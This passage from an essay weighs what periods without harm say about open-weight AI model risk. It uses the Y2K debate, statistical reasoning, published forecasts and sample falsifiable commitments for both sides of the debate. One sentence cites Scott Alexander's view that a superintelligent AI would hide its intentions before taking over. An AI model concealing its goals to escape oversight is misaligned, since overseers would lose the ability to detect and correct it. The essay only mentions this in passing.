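Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He noted that Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999 and that much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, yet neither had significant failures. If repairs were all that prevented a disaster, those countries should have had one. Thomas replied that the late starters benefited from other people's work, because suppliers had already fixed common products and new tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few pennies. Quiggin thought this hard to reconcile with the claim that engineers had to check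 vast numbers of devices one by one. He also asked why Australia should not have waited, as Italy did.

Italy is a less clear example than Quiggin suggested. According to figures Thomas quotes, Italy spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Because Italy still spent about half as much per line, the comparison can help us judge whether the American programme was too large, but not what would have happened without repairs. Eastern Europe is a better test of that, although it also depended less on computers.

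Quiggin also argued that the best estimate for critical Y2K failures in 2000 was zero, because nobody had reported any in 1999, when the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all Y2K failures to happen, with the rest in 2000. But by the rule of three, a year with no failures is compatible with an expected number of up to three. That implies up to about 5.6 for 2000 (65 ÷ 35 × 3), so there could have been several critical failures that year. Still, his method was sound, and the lack of critical failures in 1999 did count against predictions of hundreds.

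Both men had a stake in the answer, since Thomas had led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work and Quiggin had publicly doubted the threat before 2000. Their conclusions differ, but Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems, and Thomas, who calls Y2K a "near miss", accepts that people exaggerated the threat. The clock tests support Thomas's view that the faults needed fixing, but poorly prepared countries had few problems that January, which is strong evidence against the predictions of general collapse.

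People who believe that warnings about open models prevented harm could look for the same two kinds of evidence. Researchers could run GLM-5.3 against copies of software from before and after the repairs that followed Project Glasswing, much as the Swedish engineers changed their clock. If the model broke into the old versions far more often, the repairs removed a real danger. Researchers could also check whether attackers harmed organisations that never installed the fixes, the counterpart of Italy. If attackers left those organisations alone too, the repairs would be a poor explanation for the absence of harm.

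Quiggin also noticed that people who recommended expensive Y2K repairs took little personal risk, because they could credit the repairs if nothing happened, while people who recommended waiting would have been blamed for any failure. Someone who warns about open models is in a similar position unless they say beforehand which precautions would be enough to prevent the harm. If those precautions are never taken and the harm still does not come, they cannot credit precautions for its absence.

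### Delay and secrecy

Attackers may need time to use a new model. KIberblick calls the hardware requirement for GLM-5.3, at least 217 gigabytes, a "brutal" hurdle, and a criminal group would also have to connect the model to tools and choose targets. If no attack is possible in the first two months, three months without an attack provide only one month of evidence, and the ratio in the earlier example falls from 18:1 to 2.6:1.

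Someone who expects a delay before harm appears should say how long it will be. If they say two months, every month without harm after that counts fully as evidence against their prediction.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a town's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary is probably rare there. If only 10% answer, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence that burglary is rare.

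For open models, the share of attacks that investigators can trace may be far below 30%, since developers have no records from private copies. If the share were 5%, a month with no traced attacks would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 to 1. The attacks missing from the record are probably not a random sample either. A criminal who demands a ransom has to contact the victim, while a spy tries to remain unnoticed, so a lack of recorded attacks is better evidence about extortion than about espionage.

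Counting all serious attacks avoids having to work out which model was behind each one, but it makes small increases hard to detect. If there are normally 100 attacks a month, the number will vary by about 10 from month to month by chance alone, so one extra attack a month would be hard to notice, but a rise to 150 would be clear. A total can therefore test the prediction that open models will cause a large increase in attacks, though people would still have to rule out other causes, including closed models.

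### Whether past safety says anything about stronger models

Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but wrote that this absence "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". Taken literally, that is too strong, because if a catastrophe would have raised their estimate of the danger, its absence must lower the estimate at least slightly. For rare catastrophes, however, the reduction is so small that their advice is nearly right in practice.

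They were also thinking of future models, for which the calculations have a more serious limitation. A Poisson calculation assumes a constant rate, but every new release can change the rate. A hundred months without harm from models that cannot write an exploit would be weak evidence about the first month with a model that can. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for judging future risks only by past experience. An analyst who estimates the risk from observed catastrophes alone will put it at zero until the first one happens.

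The absence of harm so far is still relevant if the same people keep making the same warning. Suppose one forecaster says that each new generation of open models has a 20% chance of causing a defined harm before the next one arrives, and another says 1%. The chance of five generations without that harm is 0.8⁵, or 33%, for the first forecaster and 0.99⁵, or 95%, for the second. That outcome is 2.9 times as likely under the second forecast, even if every generation was stronger than the last. It would be a reason to trust the first forecaster's next warning less, though it would not prove the sixth generation safe.

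This works only if the forecaster gave a probability for each generation. People who warned only about some later generation begin to lose credit once the models they warned about have been released, people have had time to misuse them, and investigators who would probably have noticed harm have found none.

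## Commitments each side could make that could be proved wrong

Some researchers and forecasters have begun to publish predictions about AI harm that could be proved wrong. Few are specifically about open weights, and almost none commits anyone to changing position if it fails.

### The Belfer Center's predictions about terrorism

On 15 October 2026 Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine a failure before it happens and ask what could have caused it. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack involving AI may occur.

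In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper said the team counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds that some AI laws also use. He expects the model behind the first such attack to be either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

This prediction defines the size of the event, which makes it much more precise than Casper's earlier forecast, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that 2026 would be a "really big year for open-weight models and the risks they pose". It needs no deadline, because it concerns what the first attack will look like, but it can't be tested until an attack happens.

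The phrase "poor safeguards" makes Casper's prediction hard to prove wrong, because after an attack with a closed model, almost anyone would call its safeguards poor for having failed. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that US government auditors got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. If that counts as having poor safeguards, all four of these closed chatbots have them, and the prediction can hardly fail. Casper could fix this by naming in advance the closed models whose safeguards he considers good. For the open-weights debate, he could also give a probability that the model used will be open.

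Someone would also have to judge what counts as AI-enabled terrorism. The Binance theft cost more than six times the $1 billion cut-off, but the thieves wanted money, and nobody has shown that an AI model was essential to the theft.

### Alexander's proposal to predict and wait

In August 2026, Scott Alexander proposed on Astral Codex Ten that people worried about open models publish an honest prediction instead of campaigning for restrictions. He argued that the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once one has begun, so campaigning early would fail and use up political goodwill. He would save that goodwill for the risk of a superintelligent AI taking over, because such an AI would try to hide its intentions until it was too late to respond.

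Alexander predicted that criminals would use open models for hacking, that the damage would reach "some number of billions of dollars", and that governments would then panic and ban open weights. He made a similar argument about biology. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI would make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them 1,000 times as deadly, and he thought an anthrax campaign that killed two people instead of one would be enough to bring a ban. He allowed that defenders might prevent even a small disaster, but said he would be shocked if they did.

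Ryan Greenblatt had taken a similar position in 2025, when he estimated the deaths that open models might cause but declined to campaign against them. He wrote *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* partly to put his views on the public record.

Alexander's prediction gives a rough size for the damage but no date. It also makes two claims that people should score separately, one about damage and one about how governments will respond. The Binance theft reached that size and led to no ban, but nobody has traced it to an open model, so it tests neither claim.

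Alexander conceded one serious objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack between the time AI doubles attackers' effectiveness and the time it multiplies it by 1,000. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times is a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings. The table gives the chance that nobody attempts an attack in that interval, for invented rates of progress and of attempts.

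| Effectiveness doubles every | Length of the interval | No attempt, at one every two years | No attempt, at one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 11% | 1% |
| 2 months | 1.5 years | 47% | 22% |

Alexander replied that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, which would move the odds from the third column towards the fourth. He also thought that hacking alone would get people's attention. But a small disaster serves as a warning about open models only if investigators discover that the attacker used one. If they discovered this in 30% of cases, the bottom-right figure would rise from 22% to 64%.

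A ban after a small disaster could stop the release of stronger models, which is what Alexander's argument requires, though it could not recall the models already in circulation.

AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* argues that the risk from AI can be estimated and insured before a disaster happens. Insurers normally estimate risk from past losses, and there are few from AI. US policymakers had the same problem with terrorism in the early 2000s, but found a way to estimate the risk and insure part of it. The price of AI insurance would imply a probability of harm, as with the insurance that Gopal and colleagues proposed, and it could be set before anyone died.

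### Forecasts close to the dispute

Several groups have published forecasts that give dates and sizes for events like those in the open-weights debate. The forecasts also cover closed models, and some cover harm that doesn't involve AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. For the experts, that implies a roughly 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

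Such an event might not involve open weights. The forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and those errors would count even if every model involved was closed. The damage cut-off is also 100 times the one Casper and colleagues use. An attack that caused $5 billion in damage would be major by their definition but would not count here unless it killed 50 people.

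In the same survey, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many people would have called that a restriction on safety grounds, but the institute ruled that it did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. Because the wording was fixed beforehand, the institute could settle a question that people could otherwise have argued about for months.

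Cybercrime losses can be checked every year. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025. The experts expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. A single theft as large as Binance's would account for the whole $6 billion difference, so one year's total is poor evidence of whether AI progress is slow or rapid.

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Sempere (2026) published a forecast by Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks. Sentinel's forecasters gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or campaign would do more than $15 billion in damage by 20 April 2027, with individual forecasts from 5% to 25%. The attack would not have to involve AI, and the forecasters cited three email worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) from the early 2000s as attacks that had done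 that much damage. The forecast will be easy to score, but a costly attack would be evidence about open models only if investigators could tell what the attackers used.

*Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), comes closer to a conditional prediction about open models. In a small 2025 survey, cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made the ability to write elite exploits widely available. In the report's risk model, this means that a quarter of moderately skilled attackers gain the ability.

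That condition is about people, so a model's test score cannot show whether it has been met. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in about an eighth of Anthropic's attempts, but Anthropic's researchers were running it. Checking the condition would mean giving the model to moderately skilled people and counting how many succeed. The year also suits GLM-5.3 poorly, because its weights were public for only the last four months of 2026.

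Even whether a leading open model exists can be hard to settle. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters this about several successive years in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*. Metaculus resolved the question as "no" for 2024 and "yes" for 2025, but annulled it for 2026, so forecasts for that year are not scored.

A date alone does not make a prediction much easier to score. *AI and Biological Risk* predicted that by late 2025 AI would be able to help novices acquire and deploy biological weapons. Like Amodei's forecast, this one looks right about knowledge, but the Active Site trial counts against it on laboratory work.

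### A template for a commitment

A forecaster whose prediction fails gets a worse score but does not have to change any opinion about policy. Developers' if-then rules, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes as thresholds with commitments attached, do tie a result to an action. People who argue about open weights could use the same form for their own positions:

*If an open-weight model scores at least [score] on [test], then [outcome of a stated size] will happen within [time], as judged by [name]. If I am wrong, I will [concession].*

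The test should measure what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals. *Guardrails Under Test*, from CTC at West Point, describes a benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism that also compares how readily models help terrorists. That comparison matters a great deal for closed models, but for an open model it covers only the version people download, before anyone modifies it.

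Both sides need to agree beforehand on how to interpret an outcome, or each can count it in its own favour. In October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the teams who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, and Lambert thought this "seems like the system working". Someone on the restriction side could take the same strain as evidence of harm.

The concession should be something the speaker controls. For example, a researcher can promise to stop supporting a law, but cannot promise that a government will drop it.

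### Two illustrative commitments on cyberattacks

The commitments below are hypothetical. They use UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which Kimi K3 completed in one of ten attempts before its weights were public. UK AISI could judge whether a model meets the condition, since it planned to run its usual tests on Kimi K3 after the release.

| | Restriction side | Open-weights side |
|---|---|---|
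| Test and score | An open-weight model completes the simulated attack in at least 5 of 10 attempts | The same |
| Time window | 12 months after the weights become public | The same |
| Result that proves the speaker wrong | Attacks traced to such models do less than $100 million in damage | Attacks traced to such models do more than $1 billion in damage |
| Judge of the damage | Three investigators: each side picks one, and those two pick the third | The same |
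| Concession | Stop supporting limits on models up to that score | Accept that developers should withhold models above that score |

Using the same test, time window and panel keeps each side from choosing the evidence that suits it. If the damage falls between $100 million and $1 billion, neither side concedes anything.

Supporters of restrictions take the greater risk here, because investigators will miss many attacks. Suppose a supporter is right that open-weights models will cause an average of ten attacks a year, each costing $100 million. If investigators trace 30% of them, the expected number of traced attacks is three a year, with a 5% chance of none. If they trace only 10%, the chance of none rises to 37%, so the supporter would have to give up a correct position more than a third of the time. Extending the window to three years would bring the chance of none back to 5%.

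A supporter of limits might reasonably reject a one-year window for this reason, but they should then say what window they would accept. If they reject every window, no period without incidents, however long, could count against their claim.

### Two illustrative commitments on biology

Both biological commitments are also illustrations. They depend on a laboratory trial like Active Site's because waiting for an epidemic would take too long.

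| | Restriction side | Open-weights side |
|---|---|---|
| Test and score | An open-weight model scores at least 55% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test | The same |
| Time window | Trial results by the end of 2028 | The same |
| Result that proves the speaker wrong | The whole 95% range for the uplift is below 10 percentage points | The measured uplift is at least 10 percentage points |
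| Judge | A trial team that both sides approve, with its analysis plan published first | The same |
| Concession | Stop supporting limits on biological grounds for models up to that score | Accept that developers should withhold models at or above that score |

GLM-5.2 has already met the first condition with a score of 56.4%. The trial would compare science graduates who have the model, with its refusals removed, against graduates who have only the internet. It would use Active Site's three core tasks.

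The 10-point cut-off comes from GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which links an uplift of that size among science and engineering graduates to a rise from 0.15% to 1.0% in the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Estimating epidemic risk from laboratory success takes a lot of judgement, so either side could argue for another cut-off, as long as it did so before seeing the results.

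The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 6.6% succeed without the model, as in the Active Site trial, and 16.6% succeed with it, n is about 157. That is roughly twice the size of Active Site's groups, and if the cost rose in proportion, the trial would cost just under $4 million.

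The Active Site trial shows how this rule would work. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the other group's, and a standard calculation gives a 95% range from about 9 points lower to 6 points higher. The whole range is below 10 points higher, so a supporter of limits who had committed to the rule in early 2025 would have had to concede the biological case for limiting models of that ability. The concession would not have covered the stronger models of 2026, and the trial's participants were mostly undergraduates.

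Zhang asks how anyone can tell when a release is too risky if tests are better at raising alarms than at providing assurance. The rule for the restriction side partly answers this by setting how much assurance would be enough. A small trial with a wide uncertainty range would not meet it, even if the measured uplift were zero.

If nobody pays for the trial, both commitments are void. Developers would keep releasing weights, which suits the open-weights side better. The two sides could therefore agree on funding before they sign, or agree that developers will withhold the strongest models until the results arrive.

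### What stands in the way

Publishing a dangerous test can help an attacker, as Gopal and colleagues recognised when they held back their checklist for the 1918 virus. But a secret test lets its owner change the questions or the pass mark later. To prevent this, the owner could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. A trusted outsider could check the code when the results come in. Secrecy also helps because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.

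Disputes about which model an attacker used will be harder to settle. Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. According to ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, police allege that the suspect used AI in the planning, but the details of the case are still secret. Former members of Boko Haram told Juelich that the group began using AI years ago. If such a group carried out a major attack, a panel would have to decide which models it had used and whether they made any difference. The panel could ask whether an open model was more likely than not essential to the attack, and publish a separate count of the attacks where it could not tell.

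Companies also have money at stake. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a dispute between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, and Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so either man would find it expensive to concede. A commitment from them would be more useful than another open letter, because judges with no stake in either business could score it without considering anyone's motives.

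Finally, nobody can make a commitment on behalf of a whole side. Alexander asked who was leading the opposition to open weights and answered that "nobody's admitted to it". He described most AI safety organisations as quietly neutral. Many people also hold views from both sides. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper in favour of limits, now says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

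Commitments would therefore have to come from named individuals and organisations, and would bind only them. After a prediction failed, someone who had not signed could still say they had never believed it. But if 20 well-known supporters of limits signed the biological commitment and the trial went against them, anyone could count how many of the 20 kept their word.
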